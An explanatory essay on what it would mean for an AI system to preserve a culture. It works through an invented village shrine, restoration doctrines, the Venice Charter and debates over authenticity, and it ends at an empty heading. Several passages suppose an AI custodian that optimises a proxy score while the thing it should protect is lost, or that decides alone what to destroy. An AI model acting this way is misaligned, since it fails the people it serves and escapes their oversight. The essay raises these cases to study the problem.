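# Asking AI to preserve human culture: restoration, living heritage and authenticity

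## What does it mean to ask an AI system to preserve a culture?

Cultural heritage is what people have inherited from earlier generations and think worth passing on. Some of it is tangible, such as buildings, murals, manuscripts and tools. Intangible heritage, such as a song or a way of joining wood, lasts only as long as somebody does it or knows how to. Xinhua's *AI, other technologies to play bigger role in cultural heritage protection* (2026) gives silk craftsmanship and tea-processing as Chinese examples. People already use AI systems to inspect heritage, copy it and fill in its missing parts on a screen, and some of them would like to hand over more of the work. The obvious instruction is to "preserve" the heritage, but that gives the system very little guidance about what to do.

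In an invented example, a village shrine has a mural of a harvest procession on its back wall, and about a third of the paint has flaked away. The wall hangs on a timber frame, which the village's carpenters take apart once in a generation to replace the old posts with new ones cut to the same pattern. While they work, people sing a song in a language that a few hundred people speak. Each generation has sung it differently, dropping verses, adding names and changing the tune. The village council gives an AI system cameras, sensors, a budget, the authority to hire craftsmen, and a single instruction to preserve the shrine.

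The system could have the mural repainted. Old photographs show most of the procession, and a competent painter could make the wall look whole by the next harvest. It could instead hire a conservator to glue down the loose flakes and leave the gaps unfilled, on the view that the surviving old paint matters more than a complete picture. It could put its effort into the shrine's next renewal, ordering timber and paying apprentices, since carpenters have always rebuilt the shrine and that practice is arguably as much a part of it as the building. Or it could scan and record everything, give the files to the village, and touch nothing until the villagers have decided what they want, which might be to let the mural decay.

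These plans can conflict. New paint covers the surface that the glue was supposed to save. Nobody can take the frame apart without cracking the plaster, so a system that puts the old paint first has a reason to stop the carpenters. A scan can come before any other plan, but delaying the decision after that is also a choice, because flakes are still falling off the wall. People disagree about the song in similar ways. One person would reconstruct the oldest version, another would teach from a good recording of the present one, and a third would make sure that there are young singers and let them do what singers there have always done. A sensible person could mean any of these things, for the wall or the song, by "preserve".

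In 2008 the conservation committee of the International Council of Museums (ICOM-CC) adopted a standard set of terms because the same word could mean different things in different places, according to its *Terminology for conservation* (2008). Conservation covers all the work of understanding and caring for heritage. Preventive conservation deals with an object's surroundings, such as light, damp, pests and storage; under the 2008 definition, which CAMEO's *Preventive conservation* reproduces, it leaves the object's materials and appearance alone. Restoration is direct work on a single stable object that has lost some of its significance or function, and it usually changes how the object looks. CAMEO's *Restoration* gives retouching a painting and filling losses on a glass vessel as examples. Stabilisation, roughly what ICOM-CC calls remedial conservation, means slowing or stopping damage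 without replacing what is lost.

Even these categories overlap. Removing old varnish, for example, can be both restoration and remedial conservation (ICOM-CC, 2022). Stricter definitions would not solve the village council's problem either. The Getty vocabulary that appears in the Fitzwilliam Museum's *Conservation* entry reserves "preservation" for preventing further change and "restoration" for returning an object close to a past state. A system that took "preserve" in this narrow sense would refuse to repaint the mural. Many conservators would approve, though they have disagreed for generations about how far to restore. The same system would also forbid the carpenters to replace any posts.

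### How an AI system comes by its objective

An AI system's objective is the result its makers and users have set it to pursue. They usually convey it through a mix of instructions, examples, ratings and measured scores.

Instructions are the most familiar way to ask. In *Using street view images and visual LLMs to predict heritage values* (2026), researchers asked a language model to rank the heritage value of buildings from photographs of their façades. They carefully based the instruction on the authorities' own checklists and gave the model no worked examples. But the researchers note that the model could judge only what is visible from the street, so a carved staircase indoors or an event that had happened there could not affect a building's ranking.

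With examples, a system learns a pattern from many cases that people show it. If specialists outline the cracks in thousands of photographs of murals, the system learns to find cracks. If they also outline soot, it learns to treat soot as damage, regardless of what the soot meant to the people who lit the incense. With ratings, people compare several outputs and mark the ones they prefer, and training makes the system more likely to produce similar ones. The results depend a good deal on who does the rating, because tourists shown pictures of the shrine might well prefer bright colours that would dismay the carpenters.

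A measured score uses a formula in place of a human rater. Historic England, the public body that advises on England's historic buildings and sites, took part in a small experiment with such scores. In *Generative AI in Heritage Practice*, Witte, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe HAZEL, a chatbot they made by further training an OpenAI model to help staff revise written guidance on heritage. They compared it with ChatGPT on four readability formulas, based on features such as sentence length and syllables per word, and HAZEL did modestly better. A copyeditor then read the output by hand and found it weak on cultural sensitivity and on the technical difficulties common in heritage documents. Witte and colleagues used the formulas as a test, so the copyeditor's objections could still count. Training the chatbot on the score alone would have favoured short words and short sentences even when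 they lost the meaning.

A readability score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people value but cannot easily measure. Proxies are unavoidable, but at the shrine each one favours a particular plan. If the system is rewarded for matching the old photographs, repainting scores best. If it is rewarded for the area of original paint still on the wall, gluing the paint in place scores best, and the carpenters' work threatens the score. Counting renewals completed on time favours the carpenters, and counting hours of archived footage favours filming. Whoever chooses the measure therefore chooses the plan, perhaps without noticing. None of these measures, except to a small extent the footage, reflects whether the song survives, so the system could score very well while the last people who can sing it die.

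This gap between what people want from an AI system and what its instruction or objective says is called the specification problem. A carpenter from the next valley, hired to "preserve the shrine", would also have to guess what was wanted, but would probably know what shrines are for and would ask before doing anything drastic. Current AI systems often guess well too, because they have learned from an enormous amount of writing, including a lot about conservation. But the council cannot easily tell whose habits shaped the guess. An engineer who replaces the word "preserve" with a formula that means "keep things as they are" still doesn't close the gap.

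### Tool, agent, steward

The harm a bad guess can do depends on how much people have delegated. A tool that detects damage shows where paint is lifting. If it is wrong, a conservator may make an unnecessary inspection or a crack may go unnoticed until the next survey, but a person still decides what to do to the wall. An agent that chooses treatments decides whether to glue, clean, repaint or leave the wall alone, and gets the work done. At about this point, the system becomes an AI custodian, meaning an AI system with continuing responsibility for cultural material or practices and some freedom to decide how to care for them. A steward that shapes what a society remembers would have even broader responsibility, influencing which songs children hear, which version of the harvest procession everyone comes to see as the real one, and which archives get money for the next fifty years. Its mistakes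 would be hard to spot because the people who might object would have learned their own culture largely through it.

Moving from AI tools to AI agents is a large step because an agent would take over decisions that now depend on a restorer's judgement. Fu Youxu has restored murals for nearly four decades, mostly for the Dunhuang Academy, the institute that looks after the Mogao Grottoes in northwest China. *Healing ancient walls* (Li, 2026) reports his estimate that a restorer needs about ten years to become technically proficient, and longer to learn to judge what to do and what not to do. In Mogao's Cave 150, an earth wall had tilted forward, away from the cliff. The conventional treatment was to take the mural off, repair it and put it back. After repeated discussions, Fu and his colleagues concluded that this could irreversibly harm the painted surface, so they treated the mural and its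 supporting structure together as one unit. A damage detector could have reported the tilt, but an agent would also have had to decide whether to reject the conventional treatment.

### Present practice at Mogao and in China's heritage plan

The Mogao caves are a good example of how far delegation to AI has gone. The site has 735 caves in desert cliffs, the earliest from 366 AD, and 492 of them hold murals and painted sculptures. According to Xinhua's *Across China* (2026), the Academy's AI models, trained on tens of thousands of high-resolution images, can detect damage thinner than a human hair, and spectral analysis gives early warning of small hollows in the plaster that are invisible to the eye. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2025) describe a companion system that makes decades of condition surveys, some of them handwritten, quick to search. All of these systems are tools for people to use.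 In China Daily's *Global mural conservation standards gain momentum* (2026), Wang Wanfu, a deputy director of conservation research at the Academy, explains that early detection lets people intervene in time. *AI breathes fresh life into Dunhuang, NPC deputy says* (Xu and Ma, 2026) reports Wang Wanfu's broader view that AI should serve the whole chain of heritage protection, though the benefits Wang Wanfu names there are still efficiency and early detection.

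Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes cave doors at Mogao that open automatically when carbon dioxide builds up and close against rain and blowing sand, using data from more than 600 sensors. When humidity rises above 62 percent, salts in the plaster draw in water and dissolve, and the murals decay from within. Xinhua does not call the doors AI, and they follow rules that people wrote rather than choosing between treatments. Staff have decided that the paintings come before the visitors, so in extreme weather they stop selling tickets and seal the caves.

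The digital caves are copies, and people still choose what goes into them. Visitors can walk through a virtual Cave 285. Wang (2026) reports in *Institute's efforts key to preserving Mogao Caves* that the Academy's digitisation project had covered 290 caves by March 2026. An online "Digital Library Cave" offers 11,090 manuscripts and artefacts and has had more than 250,000 visits.

Cave 454 at Mogao most resembles the invented shrine. It was finished around 976. Under the Qing dynasty, local people made it a temple to a folk goddess and burned incense there for so long that soot covered the murals. *千年壁画前，青春与科技并肩* (李, 2026) describes the cleaning, which began in October 2024. Laboratory trials showed that the usual chemicals would make the ash spread, so Shui Biwen's team chose very soft sponges that lift soot without pulling off pigment. Elsewhere at Mogao, many Tang-dynasty reds have oxidised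 to brown. Shui wants these left as they are because the change of colour is also historical information, and allows the original red only in virtual reconstructions. Both the soot and the brown are marks of time, and the soot also comes from people praying, yet only the soot is removed. There are decent reasons for treating them differently, since soot hides the picture and a sponge can remove it safely, whereas new red would cover old pigment. But conservators had to supply those reasons, and an AI system told only to preserve the murals would have to work them out itself.

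Researchers are building systems that move towards such choices. *RED.AI Id-Pattern* (2025) describes a coordinated team of specialised AI agents that diagnoses how stone is decaying but stops short of recommending a treatment. In *EpiAgent* (2026), a language model plans and directs the restoration of ancient inscriptions through four stages, revising its decisions as results come in. It acts somewhat like an agent, but it works on images and its decisions don't lead to physical repairs. The team at the Yungang Grottoes, another Chinese Buddhist site, has deliberately limited AI's role. 李 (2026), in *他们用AI解码云冈石窟，探索文化遗产数智化保护新路径*, quotes the project's leader, Hou Miaole, as saying that AI should gather similar statues, structural data and expert opinion to give people planning a virtual restoration better evidence, rather than generate a repair itself.

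National policy in China is similar. In September 2026 the central offices of the Communist Party and the government issued a heritage plan for 2026–2030, the country's first five-year plan devoted to protecting cultural heritage, according to Wu (2026), in *China unveils first 5-year plan for cultural heritage protection*. The full text, in 新华网's *受权发布丨中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《文化遗产保护传承“十五五”规划》* (2026), mentions AI once, in the twenty-fifth of 33 tasks, alongside satellites, drones and virtual reality. A separate plan for the relics sector calls for using AI in disaster prevention, safety oversight and public services, according to 张 (2026), in *《国家文物事业发展“十五五”规划》印发*. One monitoring satellite, launched in June, already uses an AI model to spot suspicious building work near heritage sites. None of these uses lets AI choose how a relic is treated. A shortage of restorers could create pressure to allow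 that, since China has more than 760,000 immovable relics and even the Dunhuang Academy, which is unusually well staffed, has only a little over a hundred restorers.

The September plan also contains several ideas of preservation. Its drafters ask for minimal intervention and ban fakery in the name of protection. They also want residents to lead the gradual repair of old neighbourhoods, and they want contemporary forms of expression for intangible heritage. Officials can reconcile these ideas by applying them to different types of heritage. In China Daily's *Cultural heritage protection to be bolstered* (2026), they promise to keep the layouts of historic districts intact and to encourage new ways of reviving opera. This approach would fail for the invented shrine, which is a relic, a building custom and a performance, because measures that protect the mural may end the custom.

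By contrast, nobody has yet made an AI system a steward, in charge of what a society remembers. AI already affects culture without holding that role. NEMO's *Expert report explores how AI is transforming culture* summarises a UNESCO expert group's finding that AI is reshaping how people produce, share and consume culture, and that algorithms may make cultures more alike. A steward would have that kind of influence on purpose and with permission. An AI system could also become a steward without any single decision to appoint it. China's official lists hold more than 100,000 items of intangible heritage, and a new census is coming. If a ministry facing a list that long let an AI system propose which songs to record first, then which singers to fund, then which recordings to send to schools, and busy officials mostly agreed, the system would in effect be a steward.

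## Should damaged things be restored, stabilised or left to decay?

The shrine's council faces choices that Europeans were already arguing over in the mid-nineteenth century, when governments had begun paying to rescue medieval churches left half ruined by revolution and neglect. They argued mostly about buildings, and conservators later applied the same arguments to paintings and much else. Each side had a good case, but its advice goes wrong in a fairly predictable way.

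### Completing what is damaged

Eugène Viollet-le-Duc, the French architect who restored Notre-Dame in Paris, wanted damaged buildings made whole. He wrote in *Restauration* (1866, reprinted in 2017) that to restore a building is to return it to a complete state that may never have existed at any one moment. An 1875 English translation, excerpted as *On Restoration*, renders this as "could never have existed", which makes him sound perverse. But a cathedral that masons worked on for three centuries, changing the design as they went, has no single finished state to return to, so anyone who wants it whole has to work out what its builders were aiming at.

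Viollet-le-Duc's best argument was that buildings have to stand up and be useful. He thought the surest way to preserve a building was to find a use for it and serve that use so well that nobody would need to alter it again. In his view, an architect who refused to heat a church because medieval churches had no such heating was putting archaeology before the congregation's health. He wanted replacement stone to be better than the original, and iron roofs where wooden ones might burn, so that the building would stand for longer than it already had.

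He was also more careful than his reputation suggests, and concluded that absolute principles can lead to absurdity. If thirteenth-century builders had added gutters to a twelfth-century church and the top of the wall now needed rebuilding, he would keep the thirteenth-century form, because a twelfth-century cornice with gutters would be pure invention. If later builders had replaced a nave's vaults and the replacements were failing, he would usually return to the first design, but he would keep the later vaults if they were beautiful and the windows and buttresses depended on them. Where chapels had been squeezed in between older buttresses, he wanted the joints left visible so that people could see which came first.

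Restoration becomes a problem when the evidence runs out. In 1831 Ludovic Vitet, France's first inspector general of historic monuments, proposed restoring the ruined castle of Coucy only on paper. Viollet-le-Duc quotes the proposal and reports with some pride that it has since been carried out in stone, wood and iron at another castle, Pierrefonds, where he was the architect. A wrong guess on paper can be redrawn, but building it in stone can bury the evidence that would have corrected it. Viollet-le-Duc himself warned that once a restorer has made one false assumption, each logical step leads further from the truth, and better reasoning makes the result worse. Skill is therefore not much protection, so a custodian that had studied ten thousand painted processions could fill in the shrine's missing third wrongly, yet so plausibly that nobody would think to question it.

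Some philosophers still defend completing a damaged work, which they call integral restoration. The International Lexicon of Aesthetics lists Rafael De Clercq among them. De Clercq holds that decay can change how a work looks but never its artistic value. If so, restoration lets people see value that was there all along.

### Daily care instead

The English critic John Ruskin thought restoration was a lie. In a passage from *The Seven Lamps of Architecture* (1849), reprinted as *On Restoration*, he calls it "the most total destruction which a building can suffer". When weather has worn half an inch off a carving, he argues, the carver's finish has gone with it. A restorer can guess at the missing surface, or copy the worn one, which produces a new carving no better than the old one. Either way, the first step is usually to knock off the old work, as Ruskin had seen people do in Pisa, Venice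 and Lisieux. He also argues that old buildings belong partly to the people who made them and partly to everyone still to come, so the present generation has no right to destroy what the dead meant to last.

In 1877 the designer and writer William Morris turned this into a programme with the *Manifesto of the Society for the Protection of Ancient Buildings*, which calls restoration a forgery. The restorer strips away some of a building's history, stops at an arbitrary point, and fills the gap by imagining what earlier builders might have done. Medieval builders had also altered churches, often harshly, but they worked in the style of their own day, so nobody was misled. Elsewhere Morris blamed restoration on "an uneasy desire to do something, a vulgar craving for formal completeness".

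Ruskin and Morris wanted constant maintenance instead, with roofs mended and walls held up by obvious props. "Better a crutch than a lost limb", Ruskin wrote. People took this for indifference to buildings falling down, so Morris insisted in *Aims of SPAB* that timely structural repair was one of the Society's main objects. The Society still works this way. It concedes that old buildings cannot last for ever, but says that with restraint they can last as long as possible and "suffer the least alteration".

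Daily care is very good advice for someone whose roof has just begun to leak, but it is less help to someone who arrives after serious damage has been done. It would preserve the surviving two-thirds of the mural, but the village's children would still see a procession with its front missing. Morris's approach may also be one that only wealthy owners can afford, since he told those whose buildings had become inconvenient to put up another rather than enlarge the old one.

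Another problem with treating the manifesto as a rule is that Morris's ban on imitation rested on a belief about nineteenth-century Europe. He thought that architecture as a popular art had died there, so a modern workman could only fake medieval work. The shrine's carpenters never stopped practising their craft, so his reason may not apply to them. A custodian that had learned the ban without the reason would still forbid their work.

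### What is the wear worth?

Alois Riegl, an Austrian art historian who became an official in charge of monuments, asked why people want old things at all. Lamprakos, in *Riegl's "Modern Cult of Monuments" and the Problem of Value*, points out that Riegl's famous 1903 essay was the introduction to a draft law and was meant to help the state manage a growing stock of antiquities. The essay, which opens the selection of his conservation writings in *Kunstwerk oder Denkmal?* (1995), separates several values that people tend to confuse. Age value lies in visible signs that a thing is old and decaying. Historical value lies in what a thing records about one moment in human development. Use value is its practical usefulness, and newness value is the appeal of things that look fresh and complete. Burgos Vargas notes that Riegl did not define these values precisely, but the conflicts between them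 are clear enough.

In a church tower where bell-ringers have climbed the same stone stair for six hundred years, each tread has a hollow in the middle, but the mason's chisel marks are still sharp at the edges, where nobody steps. The hollows give the stair most of its age value, and they exist because people kept using it. A historian would want to rope the stair off now to protect the remaining tool marks, but that would also end the wear and lock out the ringers. The ringers would want new treads for safety, which would destroy both the hollows and the chisel marks. Someone who values the hollows would want to leave the stair alone, but it would eventually become too dangerous to climb, and the use that made the hollows would stop.

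More research on the stair wouldn't settle this, because everyone already agrees on the facts. In ERA Architects' abridged text of the essay, Riegl treats the need to keep buildings in use as just as compelling as the opposite demand, that people respect a monument's age by leaving it to decay naturally. Some scholars blame the dilemma on later conservators who misread him, but Lamprakos argues that it was in Riegl's own project from the start. This seems right, because Riegl gave officials a list of what they could lose but no way to weigh one loss against another.

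The list has also grown harder to apply. Riegl was thinking of natural wear, but Beim (2026) describes how people later extended age value to objects damaged by human violence, above all in the world wars. If that is right, a bullet hole in the shrine's wall might be worth keeping, and a custodian would need to know who fired the bullet and what people in the villages on either side now think about it.

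### Filling a gap so that it shows

Cesare Brandi, the first director of Italy's central restoration institute in Rome, worked on the narrower problem of how to make a damaged picture readable without misleading viewers about the damage. His *Theory of Restoration* (1963) starts from the idea that a restorer must treat a work of art as both an image and a historical object. The restorer should recover the image's unity as far as possible, but must not commit an artistic or historical forgery or remove every trace of the work's age.

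Brandi distinguished three periods: the time in which the artist made the work, the interval since, and the present, in which somebody looks at it and recognises it as art. A restorer belongs only to the present, and so should not invent missing parts as if they were the artist, or scrub a surface until it looks new as if the interval had never happened. They may only develop what the surviving fragments already imply. A restorer can fill a gap in the middle of a painted sleeve, because both ends of the sleeve show what was there, but cannot reconstruct a missing face when nothing around it shows whose it was.

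In the 1940s his institute developed a method called *tratteggio*, or hatching. The restorer fills the hole level with the surrounding plaster, then covers it with thin upright lines of watercolour, side by side, in colours that blend in the eye. From where a worshipper would stand, the sleeve looks whole. The lines are visible from an arm's length away, and because they are watercolour, a later restorer can remove them. One early use was in a chapel at Viterbo, north of Rome, where wartime bombing had broken the frescoes into thousands of pieces. When nobody can justifiably fill a gap, the restorer gives it a quiet tone that makes it recede, because Brandi worried that a bright bare patch would seem to come forward and turn the painting into its background.

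This is probably the most attractive of the old doctrines for the shrine's mural, but it depends heavily on the restorer's judgement. Two good restorers can disagree about whether a scrap of red was part of a banner. The method can also mislead people who don't come close or don't know what the lines mean. In a photograph taken from the door, the whole sleeve looks like old paint.

### The Venice Charter

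In 1964 a congress of architects and conservation specialists in Venice tried to agree on common rules. The International Council on Monuments and Sites (ICOMOS) adopted the result the next year, and it is now known as the Venice Charter. *Faut-il en finir avec la Charte de Venise ?* (Houbart, 2024) uses archives to show that a very small group drafted it. One member, the Belgian art historian Paul Philippot, worked closely with Brandi and brought his ideas into the text.

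Under ICOMOS's *International Charter for the Conservation and Restoration of Monuments and Sites* (1964), restoration must respect original material and authentic documents, and it "must stop at the point where conjecture begins". Replacements for missing parts must fit harmoniously with the whole but be distinguishable from the original. Restorers must respect the valid contributions of all periods, since unity of style is not the aim. They may remove a later layer to expose an earlier one only in exceptional circumstances, when the later layer is of little interest and the earlier one is of great value and in good enough condition to justify the loss. The Charter's article on excavations rules out all reconstruction except putting fallen original pieces back together.

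Suppose a scan of the shrine wall finds an older painted procession beneath the one people know. The Charter would almost certainly rule out uncovering it, because the upper painting matters to the village and nobody can know the state of the lower one without removing what covers it. Viollet-le-Duc might have been tempted to uncover it anyway. The same article of the Charter adds that a decision about what to destroy "cannot rest solely on the individual in charge of the work". A custodian that assessed the wall, chose the treatment and hired the painter on its own authority would breach that rule.

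Another article that Philippot supplied would cause trouble there, because it allows people to detach a wall painting from its building only when nothing else would preserve the painting. Detaching the mural might be the one way to keep the old paint and let the carpenters carry on, but their custom is not a valid reason under the article.

The word "distinguishable" leaves open who should be able to tell the difference. After a man attacked Michelangelo's *Pietà* in 1972, a Vatican team under Deoclecio Redig de Campos, one of the Charter's signatories, rebuilt the Madonna's damaged face and arm. The new material was removable and distinguishable from the marble, yet the statue looked whole again. The philosopher Mark Sagoff objected. The Lexicon summarises the purist complaint that such work, however convincing, compromises the object as the product of the artist's own hand and so deceives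 people. The obvious reply is that if the face had been left smashed, the statue would mostly have reminded people of the attack.

### Retire it or keep it?

The Charter's authority has been in doubt almost since it was adopted. The American delegates walked out in 1964 over the ban on reconstruction. By the mid-1970s Japan was pointing out that the rules were hard to apply to wooden buildings. ICOMOS spent years trying to revise the text and failed, partly because many more countries and specialists had to agree by then.

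The argument over the Venice Charter intensified around its sixtieth anniversary in 2024. Laurajane Smith, founding chair of the Association of Critical Heritage Studies, said in a keynote at the ICOMOS general assembly that she would like to see the Charter "retired", as Houbart, Belleflamme and colleagues report in *Decoding the Venice Charter*. Her association regards it as a symbol of an official way of talking about heritage that favours old, grand, expert-approved places and the Western stories that go with them. Houbart defends the Charter but acknowledges that it does not address intangible heritage, communities' part in decisions, inclusion or climate change.

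She defends the Charter on the grounds that people still need something in common to argue about. In her view, heritage work has split into dozens of specialisms, and sixteen general articles that everyone has read are always available, even if a specialist tool would be better for any given job. She would keep the Charter as a landmark but stop treating it as a standard. British practitioners have kept closer to it than to the Nara Document of 1994, which widened the idea of authenticity. In *Imbuing Principles of Care*, Lingle, Henderson and Fredheim (2024) ask whether this reflects the quality of the Charter's principles or a professional dislike of uncertainty.

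Smith and Houbart are closer than they sound, since neither wants anyone to apply the text mechanically. An engineer would be tempted to do so because it is brief, famous and written as rules, but would first have to choose a language. The French original says that restoration must remain exceptional, while the official English version says only that it is "a highly specialized operation". Houbart names the translator as Lord Euston, who then led Morris's own anti-restoration society, so enthusiasm for restoration is unlikely to explain the weaker wording. The English text also tells restorers to make necessary new work "distinct from the architectural composition", whereas the French treats such work as a matter of architectural composition. Houbart and colleagues note that critics have often blamed the English wording for additions that clash with the old building more than they need to.

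### Letting things go

All these positions assume that somebody should try to slow the loss. Caitlin DeSilvey, a geographer, questions this in *Curated Decay* (2017). She argues that a thing can still matter to people as it decays, sometimes because it is decaying, and that looking after it can include attending to its end. One of her cases is Orford Ness, a shingle spit on the English coast, where the National Trust has let some Cold War weapons laboratories crumble. The archaeologist Cornelius Holtorf makes a related argument about loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. He thinks heritage professionals treat every loss as a harm, even though loss also helps create heritage. The Bamiyan Buddhas in Afghanistan, for example, became far more famous after the Taliban blew them up in 2001.

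*The Transactional Nature of Heritage Conservation* links the urge to keep things beyond their natural life to an age obsessed with perpetual youth. A simpler argument for letting some things decay is that every generation adds to the stock of things worth keeping, while money and skilled labour do not grow to match, so people are already choosing what to let go, whether or not they admit it.

The objection is that this lets owners justify neglect. An owner who doesn't want to fix a roof can now claim to be leaving the building to nature on principle, and the places allowed to rot may well be those whose users have the least influence. The objection does not refute DeSilvey, but it suggests a test of whether the people responsible would have made the same choice if the repair had been free, and whether those who used the place agreed. Ruskin would have accepted decay on these terms. He wrote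 that a building's last day must come, but "let it come declaredly and openly". An AI custodian with a fixed budget would need oversight, because letting things decay is nearly always the cheapest plan and there is always some argument for it.

### Do little, and nothing that cannot be undone

Many conservators work without choosing among these theories and rely instead on two modest rules. The first is minimal intervention. Historic England's *Principles of Repair for Historic Buildings* calls for retaining as much significant old fabric as possible and keeping changes to a minimum. The second is reversibility, which the Institute of Historic Building Conservation, a British professional body, lists among the field's common principles in its *Conservation Professional Practice Principles* (2017). People often credit the Venice Charter with this rule, as Lingle and colleagues do, but the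 word "reversibility" does not appear in it.

Both rules are hard to follow in fairly ordinary cases, though they seem ideal for a custodian whose judgement nobody yet trusts. Cleaning is the standard example. Lamarque (2022), in *Conservation, aesthetics of*, observes that removing dirt from a painting usually counts as conservation, but the dirt cannot be put back. Nobody could return the incense soot to the wall of Mogao's Cave 454 as the worshippers left it. Adhesive that has soaked into porous plaster can never be fully removed either. Lingle and colleagues report that a significant number of practitioners now question reversibility on ethical as well as practical grounds. Some conservators ask only that a treatment allow the object to be treated again later, which is easier to achieve.

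Minimal intervention has a different weakness, which is that it sets no period over which to add up the interventions. A conservator could re-glue the mural's flakes every ten years, which is a light treatment each time but adds up to ten treatments in a century. Or the council could add a gutter, which changes the shrine's appearance but keeps the wall dry. The gutter is the larger intervention this year, but quite possibly the smaller one over a century.

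Doing nothing also carries risk. If the wall sheds one per cent of the original painting each year, a council that deliberates for ten years loses a tenth of the picture. No restorer would be allowed to scrape off that much, but this loss would not appear in the custodian's log of treatments.

For the shrine's mural, the doctrines would instruct a custodian roughly as follows.

| Doctrine | What to do with the mural |
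|---|---|
| Viollet-le-Duc | Study every trace and old photograph, then have a painter complete the procession in sounder materials |
| Ruskin and Morris | Keep the wall dry, secure the flakes, use props that look like props, and repaint nothing |
| Riegl | Find out whether people value its age, its evidence or its use, and expect to sacrifice some of one for another |
| Brandi | Hatch in the gaps that the surrounding paint explains, and tone down the rest |
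| Venice Charter | Secure the old paint, respect later layers, stop at guesswork, make additions recognisable, and never decide alone what to destroy |
| Managed decay | Record the mural, agree openly with the village to let it go, and keep attending to it as it goes |
| Minimal intervention and reversibility | Fix only what is about to fall, with an adhesive that allows later treatment |

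## What makes a repaired or rebuilt thing authentic?

When the shrine's carpenters next take the frame apart, they will replace any posts that have rotted, and after enough renewals none of the first posts will be left. A visitor could ask whether it is still the old shrine. Philosophers call this puzzle the Ship of Theseus, after a ship that the Greek biographer Plutarch said the Athenians repaired by replacing its planks as they decayed. In the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder by supposing that a man had saved all the old planks and reassembled them in the same order. Both ships would then have a good claim to be the original, but they cannot both be it.

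Anyone who calls one of these ships authentic, meaning that it truly is what people take it to be, needs a view about what makes it the same ship. The answer might be its original material, its shape and design, or the technique used to make it, in which case new planks count if shipwrights cut them in the old way. Other people would ask whether the ship still does its job, is still in its old setting, or has had somebody looking after it continuously.

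Two real places make the choice harder. At Ise, one of Japan's most sacred Shinto shrines, carpenters have rebuilt the main buildings about every twenty years since the seventh century, except for a gap of more than a century during a period of civil wars. They use fresh cypress and build on an empty plot beside the old ones. In Warsaw, the Second World War destroyed about 85 per cent of the historic centre, and Poles rebuilt it between 1945 and 1966 to look much as it had before.

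| Criterion | Ship repaired with new planks | Ship reassembled from old planks | Ise | Warsaw's Old Town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original matter | No | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Form | Yes | Yes | Yes, with small changes | Largely, from the street |
| Technique | Yes, if the shipwrights kept the old methods | Yes, for the planks themselves | Yes | In part |
| Function | Yes, if it still sails | Only if somebody sails it | Yes | Yes, people live and trade there |
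| Setting | Yes, if it stays in its harbour | Only if somebody returns it there | Yes, on alternating plots | Same streets, changed city |
| Continuous care | Yes | No | Yes, apart from the long gap | No, the war broke it |

If authenticity depends on original material, the reassembled ship has a strong claim to it and Ise has none, although worshippers have good reason to think of Ise as ancient. If it depends on form, everything in the table qualifies, but so would an exact copy of Ise in a theme park. Technique explains well what is old about Ise, where carpenters who worked on one rebuilding can teach those who will do the next. It explains much less about Warsaw, where the strongest argument is that people who had lost their city wanted it back. The invented shrine needs more than one criterion, because its frame is authentic by technique and its mural by material. A custodian that applied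 a single criterion to the whole building would probably mistreat one of them.

Ordinary people disagree about the ship too. In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Rose, Machery and colleagues put a version of the case to 2,722 people in 22 countries. John has replaced every plank of his rowboat, Drifter, over thirty years, and has just built a second boat from the old planks. Two friends disagree about which boat is Drifter. Among the 2,426 people who passed a comprehension question, 64 per cent chose the repaired boat. The figure was 82 per cent in Italy and 50 per cent in Mongolia, while 71 per cent of participants from the Nasa, an indigenous group in Colombia, chose the boat made of old planks. People on both sides were about 79 per cent certain on average.

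These results are a reason to distrust anyone who says the answer is obvious, but they can't establish which cultures value matter and which value form. Some groups were small, with only 56 Nasa and 38 Bedouin participants. In the story, the repairs are normal maintenance and the friends are planning an outing, which may have led participants to favour the boat in use. Participants also had to choose one boat. *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020) argues that the tests have no bearing on whether the case is a genuine puzzle, since people can disagree with one another without being puzzled themselves. When researchers also let British and American participants answer that each boat is Drifter in a sense, that was usually the most popular answer.

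### The World Heritage test

Officials cannot give that answer when deciding whether to list a place. Under a 1972 treaty, countries nominate places for UNESCO's World Heritage List, ICOMOS advises on the cultural ones, and a committee of 21 member states decides. *From Warsaw to Mostar* (Cameron, 2008) traces how the Committee has handled authenticity, a word that does not appear in the treaty. The Committee's first guidelines, in 1977, required a cultural site to pass a "test of authenticity" in design, materials, workmanship and setting. Later changes to a building could count as authentic if they had artistic or historical value of their own. All four qualities are physical, so it must have seemed that an expert could judge authenticity by inspecting the site.

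Poland nominated Warsaw the next year. ICOMOS first doubted that the rebuilt centre met the rule, then recommended listing it, citing excellent documentation and the patriotic feeling that had made the place a symbol. The Committee's executive group was divided and postponed the decision. Michel Parent, a French inspector of monuments, wrote a report to help members decide. He conceded that a town entirely destroyed and rebuilt should not, at first sight, be on the List, however good the work. But he thought that authenticity "is relative and depends on the nature of the property involved", and gave Japanese wooden temples and European stained glass as examples. He suggested that Warsaw might qualify as history even if it could not as art.

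The World Heritage Committee listed Warsaw in 1980. ICOMOS had by then based the site's authenticity on the rebuilding itself, so Warsaw qualified as a post-war achievement rather than as an old town. The executive group added that no other reconstruction should be listed. The Committee also tightened its guidelines to accept reconstruction only when it was based on complete and detailed documentation and "to no extent on conjecture". Cameron observes that this condition is technically impossible to meet.

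The Committee then applied its rule unevenly. In 1983 it listed Rila Monastery in Bulgaria as a symbol of the nineteenth-century Bulgarian revival rather than as a medieval survival, although ICOMOS had objected that the monastery was almost entirely reconstructed. In 1985 it put off a decision on the walled city of Carcassonne in France because nineteenth-century builders had altered the ramparts. In 1988 it accepted Rhodes despite what ICOMOS called its "pseudo-medieval monuments". East Germany withdrew its nomination of Dresden's rebuilt centre in 1990 after the executive group declined to recommend it. In 1997 the Committee listed Carcassonne, partly because of the same nineteenth-century work, which was by Viollet-le-Duc and had influenced conservation ever since.

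These decisions seem less arbitrary if a thing is always authentic *as* something, rather than simply authentic or not. Carcassonne's ramparts are doubtful as untouched medieval fortifications but genuine as Viollet-le-Duc's restoration. The danger is that almost anything is authentic under some description, and even a forged Vermeer is authentic as a forgery. Somebody therefore has to decide which description counts, and the 1977 test included no way to make that choice.

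### What changed at Nara

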